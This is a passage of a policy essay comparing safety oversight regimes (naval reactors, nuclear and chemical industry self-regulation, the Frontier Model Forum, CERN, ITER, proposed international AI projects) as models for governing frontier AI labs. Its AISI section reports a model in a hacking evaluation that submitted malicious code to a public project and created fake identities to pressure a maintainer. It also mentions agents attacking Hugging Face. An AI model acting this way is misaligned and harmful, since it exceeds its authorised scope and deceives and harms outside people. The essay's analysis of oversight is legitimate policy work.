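The Navy also had failures outside the reactor office's main responsibilities. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface. The manager responsible for building a submarine cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement until engineers with separate authority have approved the options. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

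Secrecy makes the US Navy's nuclear record harder to check, and the programme has had lapses. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had leaked small amounts of radioactivity for about two years. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme for cheating on tests for reactor instructors, after one sailor reported the scheme.

A government AI project could copy the naval reactor program's long term of office, on-site representatives and separate control of waivers, but not its decades of experience with one well-understood technology. Naval reactors also change slowly, while a frontier lab may release a new model every few months, before anyone has much experience with the last one.

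### When the tester caused the incident

A small example from AI involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

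Several safeguards were missing. The institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that necessary. Some instructions were also wrong and made the task appear impossible by the intended route. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as newer models improved.

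So the rule was inadequate, and general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic only on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began. The institute then acted fast, ending all the runs within an hour of the alert and publishing an account of its own mistakes the following month. By comparison, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better-designed tests. It made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, and reported on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The remedies fit the failures, but the institute both set the conditions for restarting and judged that it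 had met them.

The institute's investigation was not very independent either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model acted as it did. All six authors worked at the institute and collaborated closely with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis. Only a few researchers at the two organisations could read the full records. Both organisations had a stake in the answer, since the institute would look better if the model was mainly to blame and Anthropic would look better if the test was. The institute was also sharing the records with METR for an outside review. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

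Parliament provided most of the outside scrutiny, and it began slowly. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister to ask about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her letter did not mention the institute's incident, which was already public. Three days later the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself" (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Another committee heard from former lab employees and four AI companies, and then from the institute and senior officials on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

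OpenAI received subpoenas and a lawsuit from California over its own incident, while the institute faced questions from politicians. That difference may be fair, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company and the attempts in the British test failed. Still, a private company in the institute's position might have faced a regulator or a court. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in British AI regulation. Legislators who fill those gaps will have to decide whether the new rules also apply to the government's testers.

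## Can companies enforce safety rules on one another?

Competing companies sometimes set up a body to police their whole industry, usually after an accident at one of them hurts the rest. American nuclear utilities did this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it seems to have worked. Chemical companies tried it after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but the results were much poorer at first. AI companies have a weaker body than either of those industries has, but three of the largest labs are planning a stronger one.

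### Why a rival might care

The public tends to blame an entire industry for one company's disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

An invented example shows how this could lead AI labs to police each other. Suppose there are six labs, and a serious accident at any of them would cost each one $10 billion in lost business. One lab could gain $400 million by skipping a safety test, but doing so would raise the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That adds $100 million to the lab's own expected losses, so it would still profit from skipping the test. It also adds $500 million to the combined expected losses of the other five,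 so they have good reason to stop the lab from skipping it.

But each of the five loses only $100 million and may prefer to let the others act first, which is the free-rider problem. A careless company may also join a safety scheme to improve its reputation without changing anything, and if outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, the scheme helps hide its carelessness. Labs also risk a rival's inspector learning how they train their models.

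### How nuclear utilities police each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities for up to two years.

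INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The larger reviews involve 18 to 25 specialists, including people from other utilities, who watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO scores the plant overall from 1 to 5 against standards that often go further than the law, and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person.

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Its influence comes from several other sources.

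The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has used peer pressure to influence utilities. In a 1994 book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described annual meetings at which its head showed the utilities' chief executives one another's scores. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

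INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and a plant's results affect its premiums. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal rules require plants to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance, so they have little practical choice about joining, even though membership is formally voluntary.

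If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the regulator, the NRC, finds out. King and Lenox wrote that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures combine. The NRC shut it down in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing report on its management, and the company's president and chairman both left within months. INPO may have had more influence than the NRC over who ran the plant.

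Devanney argues that utilities created INPO because they realised they were insuring each other. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if claims from an accident at any plant in the country exceed that plant's own liability cover. This shared liability was probably not the main motive in 1979, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident (the limit is now more than $150 million). Utilities probably worried more that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

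American plants have performed well since then. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also took time to establish its authority, and some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS. It has missed problems too, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

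INPO keeps its reports secret so that plant staff will speak frankly, which leaves the public less informed. GAO found that over two years the NRC decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. A regulator can also come to rely on the industry's inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

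That worry has returned. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Meanwhile, several new reactor companies are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others say they may join later, and most have yet to build a reactor. If they stay out and the NRC inspects less, the newest designs could get the least scrutiny.

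### A code without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body for chemical companies, adopted its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required every member to sign up. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Companies had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify how much waste to cut.

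Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

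The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type, and a company improved if its plants' emissions fell relative to their predictions from one year to the next.

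Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that method can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study is stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement.

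Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so a trade body looking only at its members' progress could easily have declared success. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster than they had before, but members did not.

In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. In a separate paper that year, they found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary code may work tolerably well where carelessness is expensive for the company itself.

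The association eventually added outside checks. In 2002 it answered its critics by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Andrew King has since argued that successful programmes usually have impartial checks on compliance and an outside threat, such as regulation or a campaign group (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

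INPO had both of these. Its industry was also easier to police. When the utilities founded INPO, there were few of them and most had a local monopoly, so they could lend each other engineers without losing customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Those six were still the only members in March 2026, according to a copy of the forum's *Membership* page. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese lab was a member.

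The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and representatives of the members sit on its board. Its three tasks, according to its *Our mission*, are to identify good safety practices, advance safety research and help people share information. It has published a series of technical reports on safety frameworks and helps fund outside research.

The most practical part of its work is an agreement of March 2025 under which members warn each other about three kinds of problem:

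- flaws in models, such as a "jailbreak" that gets past the safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. This probably makes their models safer, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But these exchanges don't reveal whether a member skipped a test. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum warned against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, which serves a different purpose.

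| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Its own staff and people from other utilities | Each company checks itself | Nobody, as part of its stated tasks |
| What they check | How well the plant runs, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Progress in adopting management practices | Nothing comparable |
| Cost of a poor result | Embarrassment, higher premiums, pressure on the board, possible suspension | Offers of help and gentle pressure | None stated |
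| Regulator behind it | One that can shut any plant | Pollution regulators, with no formal part in the programme | The EU can withdraw a model; American regulators have no express power to |
| Competition between members | Weak at first | Strong | Very strong |

The forum does not claim any power to inspect a lab, fine it or delay a release. Like most associations, it could presumably expel a member, but the expelled lab would lose little except the shared warnings. The other members would no longer receive that lab's warnings, so they would have a reason to keep it in the forum.

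### What competition law allows

Competition law generally allows rivals to do what the forum does now, which is to share information about threats, research safety together and write a standard that each company is free to adopt. They have to be careful not to exchange prices or product plans.

A joint slowdown is much riskier legally. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Any of their companies may lawfully slow down alone, but an American court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output, which the Sherman Act usually forbids.

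Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law if they enforce safety rules on one another. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban, saying that a belief that competition itself is harmful is no defence and that people who hold it have to take it to Congress.

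Governments have also acted against companies that agreed to limit technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might be more lenient with labs that agreed to a short pause tied to a specific hazard, because they would be holding back a danger rather than a safety improvement, but a lab's lawyers could not promise that.

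A government can remove the antitrust risk. In 2015 Congress protected companies from antitrust suits for sharing information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against such suits. The government used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

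Government approval protects companies from antitrust law only if it is formal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The White House Accord asks its signatories to meet and set standards, but it is nonbinding, so under that precedent it probably would not protect them if they also agreed to slow down AI development.

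### A body with real power

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. By mid-July, he, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed on the government's role (Constantin, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026).

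By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The reports do not describe how the authority would enforce its standards.

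The plan is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine a firm or bar a person from the business, and these penalties matter because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Without that legal support, the AI version would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program.

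To work more like INPO, the authority would need permanent inspectors with access to the labs' records. INPO borrows engineers from its members, but the authority could not borrow many inspectors from rival labs, because the inspectors would learn too much. It would also need a duty to report serious breaches to a regulator that could stop a release. And labs would have to lose something valuable if they left. Congress could make membership compulsory, or insurers, cloud companies and government buyers could refuse to deal with a lab that had not passed inspection. If the members organised that refusal themselves, it might count as an illegal boycott.

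Smaller companies fear this kind of power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, The Straits Times reported. A large lab could easily afford a $20 million test, but a start-up might not be able to.

Companies have used safety rules against competitors before. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer also sat on the committee that interpreted the industry's boiler safety code. In 1971 he helped obtain an official letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the engineering society that issued the code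 liable.

The objection is a good reason to keep the labs from controlling the body, but a weak reason to leave companies out of it, since a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as anyone else's. The rules could cover only frontier labs, as Amodei's proposed law would. Fees could rise with revenue, and a company that failed a test could appeal to someone outside the industry. Directors from outside the labs should hold a majority of board seats. Almost all of INPO's directors are utility executives, which suits an industry with few new entrants better than it would suit AI.

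Government approval of the rules would help too, although officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad rule, as they would with licensed private regulators. Even an American body with compulsory membership would have no authority over labs that operate only in China, so covering those labs would require an agreement between governments.

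## Could a project run by several governments enforce its rules?

Nobody has set up an intergovernmental project to build frontier AI, so the evidence comes from proposals and from projects that governments already run together, such as the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion reactor ITER.

### Three models

People use "CERN for AI" to mean anything from a laboratory that only studies safety to a single joint developer of the most capable models. The real CERN pools European money for machines that no single country would buy. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which decides by simple majority. A council like that could order its own staff to delay a model's release, but it would have no authority over other developers.

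In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a joint civilian project for both countries and companies. It would first secure its chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then combine its members' resources to make models more capable.

Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to build a global satellite network, worked more like a company. Members held shares, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the system and used it. A country that expects to provide most of the funding is more likely to join on these terms, but its share of the votes also makes it the hardest member to overrule.

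The third model adds a ban on rivals. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a highly secure facility that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would stop anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Without competitors, the project could spend as long as it needed on a safety test. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a similar plan that pairs one joint training facility with an inspectorate. Under this plan, only countries that agreed to verifiable rules could import large numbers of chips.

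### MacAskill's design

In the note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to test.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later as an ordinary member.

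The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations outside the project unless the project approved it. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would get some of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

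Votes would follow equity, with one exception for companies.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% | Only if a country buys it |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need a larger majority. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that builds it, limiting what values it may have, and enforcing the treaty.

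### Who could approve a risky release?

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the United States wants to release it anyway. MacAskill's note contains two different rules for this decision. In the main proposal, a release needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

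| Rule | Who can approve the release | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two-thirds of votes, if every share votes | The United States with 14.7 points from others | The United States alone, or others with more than a third of the votes |
| Two-thirds of votes, if companies own the 23% | The United States alone | The United States alone |
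| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States with at least five other founders, if they have enough votes | The United States alone, or any four founders |

If every shareholder votes, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the vote, a third of a point above the threshold. The eight could not block a release by themselves, because their 15% is far short of a third. They would need another 18.4 points from countries that had bought shares or received reserved ones.

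The third row of the table is more worrying. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought all 23% on sale, only 77 of every 100 shares would count in a vote. The United States would then hold 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the vote, just enough to approve any major decision alone. The reserved shares may not carry votes either, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, and countries that receive shares for good behaviour have invested nothing. That would raise the American share of the vote to 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6%. The project could also start with the American share this high, because the 23% would go on sale in stages.

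The United States has two-thirds of the vote on its own whenever 78 or fewer of the 100 shares carry votes. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Forethought note defends the American share as perhaps the best feasible, but does not address this arithmetic. The treaty could fix the problem by capping the American vote at 52%, or by restoring the requirement for six founders, which works however the shares end up.

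The voting rules can prevent a new release, but even the stricter rule covers only some decisions. Starting or continuing a training run is on neither list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably approve one by itself. It could also change the 10^27 limit. The other members could not withdraw a model after its release under either rule, because together they have at most 48% of the votes. They also could not punish the United States for breaking the treaty, since enforcement is a major decision.

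### Locks on the machines

MacAskill therefore adds two technical backstops. The founders' leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt and divide its models' weights so that decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders.

The note suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from 1979, for the second backstop. If the secret is the number 7, it can be hidden in a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One founder gets the point (1, 10) and another gets (2, 13). A line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, so neither founder can find the secret alone, but the two points together fix the line and reveal the 7. A curve of degree five takes six points to fix, so nine founders could each hold one point and any six could recover the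 secret. In practice, the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights, and the arithmetic would use remainders so that fewer than six points would reveal nothing about the key.

Opening this lock depends on how many founders provide their points, regardless of their shares. Four founders could keep a stored model locked by withholding their points, even if the United States had enough votes to release it. Six founders could unlock a copy without the United States.

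However, a model has to be decrypted before it can run, and someone who controls the data centre might then copy it unless the chips hide the weights even from their owner. Brundage wrote in late 2024 that the protected parts of existing chips were too small for a full-size frontier model, and that the biggest AI data centres were not very secure. Newer chips may do better, but the project would have to rely on them to protect the weights from the host country's intelligence service.

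Bostrom describes a different kind of switch, which foreign governments could use to protect their investment in an American company under his open global investment model. Each of *M* countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while at least *N* messages arrive. The machines stop once *M* − *N* + 1 countries refuse. With nine countries and *N* set at nine, any one of them could stop the project. If *N* were six, stopping it would take four refusals, and if *N* were four, it would take six.

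A host government could defeat an ordinary kill switch by blocking the shutdown signal. Bostrom's version is safer against this because blocking its messages turns the machines off. But a network failure or a saboteur could also turn them off, so the project would need a grace period, during which the host could keep using the machines.

MacAskill accepts that Washington might refuse any foreign kill switch. As a fallback, he proposes that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if others break the agreement. This would be easier to accept but much weaker. If the United States owned half the chips and the eight other founders shared the rest equally, each of the eight could destroy about 6% of the project's computing power. Even if all eight did so, the American half would still be running.

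### A host willing to use force

All these locks work only if the chips check for permission in a way nobody can remove, the host has no large stock of unlocked chips, and a finished model has not already leaked. A government with soldiers at the data centre could take its time getting around the permission check. It could order engineers to bypass it or have a domestic chip company supply replacement chips.

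The closest precedent is from nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American warheads stationed in NATO countries, partly so that an ally could not seize and use them. The locks only had to hold until American troops there could respond. In a joint AI project, Britain or the Netherlands would have no troops near an American data centre to respond if the United States broke the locks.

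Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other states could maintain a balance of power by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the chips already installed would keep working, and if AI were improving quickly, the host country might need them for only a few more months. Technical locks would probably help most if they delayed a seizure and made it obvious while allies still had something to bargain with.

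### CERN judges its own risks

Member governments gave CERN legal immunities so that no one country could control it. Chatham House sees these immunities as protection from political pressure, but they also make it harder for outsiders to enforce rules. CERN, whose site crosses the French-Swiss border, writes its own safety rules. Under an agreement signed in 2010, the two countries' radiation authorities review its facilities together and visit them.

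In 2008 two critics asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop CERN's new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN's own review had already found no danger, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. The physics was convincing, but CERN wanted to run the machine and had also chosen who reviewed its safety. An AI project with CERN's immunities would be asking the world to trust its judgement on a much less settled question.

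CERN's voting rule would also be hard to transfer. If each country had one vote and a simple majority decided, five of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal could release a model against American wishes. The United States would be unlikely to accept that while paying for half the project.

### How a regulator held up ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The European Union pays almost half the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists votes that reflect these contributions, with 45% for the EU and about 10% for each of the others.

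ITER's founding agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity for the most important choices, such as the total budget, the head of the organisation and any waiver of its immunity. But according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*, the project must obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, radiation and the environment even though it is an international body, so nuclear safety is not left to the members' votes.

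The French nuclear regulator, ASN, authorised the reactor in stages. It set "hold points", steps that ITER could not take without ASN's approval. One covered the assembly of the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that will contain the hot fuel. ITER applied for approval in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide.

It refused a week before the deadline. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) gave detailed reasons:

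- ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe.
- The shielding design was unfinished, and heavier shielding would put more weight on the concrete slab under the machine.
- The model of the building left out recent design changes and some damage already found, including places where the slab had separated from its earthquake supports.
- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the machine, were the wrong shape in places, so the planned welding might not work.

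The regulator asked for a thorough design review, ideally with outside experts, and warned ITER not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to reverse.

Work on the site continued. Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety department, described the decision in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as a normal part of licensing that had not yet affected the schedule. Perrier took the hold point to mean that ITER could not weld the first two sections together, but the regulator, ASN, had written more broadly that assembly could not begin. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into the pit, and ASN recorded this in its annual report without calling it a breach.

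The regulator's doubts were justified. By the end of 2022 ITER had announced a further delay because of defects in the vessel and corrosion in its heat shields, and the section in the pit needed repairs. Inspectors found "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some of the faults. ITER had planned to start operating in 2018, then in 2025, and it now plans to run its first fusion experiments in 2035. The refusal did not cause most of that delay, since ITER would have had to fix the defects anyway, but it stopped ITER from welding faulty parts together first.

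ITER still needs permission to assemble the vessel. By July 2026 it had placed six of the nine sections in the pit, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The regulator's successor, ASNR, reported that ITER planned to submit a new application in 2026 and that its safety organisation still needed work. In April the regulator also agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure-equipment rules that fitted it badly, because they were designed for ordinary reactors, where pressure is the main load. The regulator kept its oversight of the design, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026).

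This is the best evidence that an intergovernmental project can accept an outside regulator with the power to stop it. Governments as hostile to one another as Russia and the United States agreed in advance that a French authority could refuse permission. MacAskill's draft treaty requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, adopted by a two-thirds vote of members, but it names no outside body to decide whether the project has complied.

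ITER's arrangement would be difficult to copy. Half of the AI project would be in the United States, whose government would have the most votes and could appoint the regulator's leaders. American law also gives no agency the power to license a frontier model. A regulator staffed by several members, with legal authority in every host country, would be more independent. It would also have to act much faster than ITER's. ITER's builders could wait years for permission because no rival was about to finish first and nobody could copy the reactor and run it elsewhere.

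### Intelsat's votes and rivals

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s. It accepted some shared control because it wanted the prestige of an international organisation, according to Forethought. Under the interim agreement of 1964, it had about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. Permanent agreements capped any member's vote at 40% from 1973. The American share continued to fall as other countries used the satellites more.

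MacAskill hopes to repeat this. His treaty would also be interim, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But the United States could block any amendment, and it might have little reason to give up votes once the project had built the most powerful technology in the world. It had more reason to share control of telephone and television links in the 1970s, because it needed other countries to connect to.

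Intelsat also never controlled its competitors. The Soviet Union and its allies formed a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members had to consult it before they set up separate international systems, but it could only make recommendations. The United States, its largest shareholder, helped to end its monopoly when President Reagan decided in 1984 that private competitors were in the American national interest. The first of them launched a satellite in 1988.

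### Slowness, spies and deadlock

ITER's schedule suggests that a project run by several governments could move slowly. Chatham House points out that an AI project could expand its computing power much faster than physicists can build an accelerator, because chips and servers come in standard units. Making decisions would take longer than buying equipment. The 52% American vote solves this for ordinary decisions, but only by letting the United States make them alone.

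Deadlock can help or harm safety. A model stays unreleased if members cannot agree on whether to release it, but a training run continues if they cannot agree on whether to halt it. So a large majority should have to approve a dangerous step, while a small minority should be able to stop one. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a national project is similar in that resuming a halted run would take a supermajority of its board.

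A small blocking minority could abuse its power, though. Brundage worries that a member with a secret project might vote for delays so that it can catch up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no such interest. They would need expert help to judge a safety test, so whoever chose the experts would have a good deal of influence. It might be simpler to put a time limit on each halt and let only a larger group extend it.

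Espionage is a harder problem. Bostrom argues that an international civilian laboratory would have trouble keeping secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company formed by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons. Brundage proposes dividing technical secrets among teams so that no one person could take them all, but admits that too much separation could make it impossible for members to trust the project.

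Limiting membership to close allies would reduce the risk of theft but leave more countries outside with a reason to compete. China could buy shares under MacAskill's plan, but the United States would have a permanent majority. Bostrom very much doubts that all the capable countries would currently agree to give up their own projects. If China refused, the members could cut off trade with it but could not make it stop training models.

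MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it is more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will work out how to control AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a single project.

### An inspectorate instead?

Some critics consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They think governments mainly lack the will and authority to enforce limits, and that more research will provide neither. The version that seems politically realistic, a new public laboratory in Europe, might become another developer trying to catch up. CFG, a Brussels think tank that supports one, estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. By comparison, MacAskill projects that the largest single training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

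These critics would rather have a treaty that bans the most dangerous work, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both called for an AI body of this kind. It could inspect existing labs without first persuading them or their governments to merge, and it would have no model of its own to protect.

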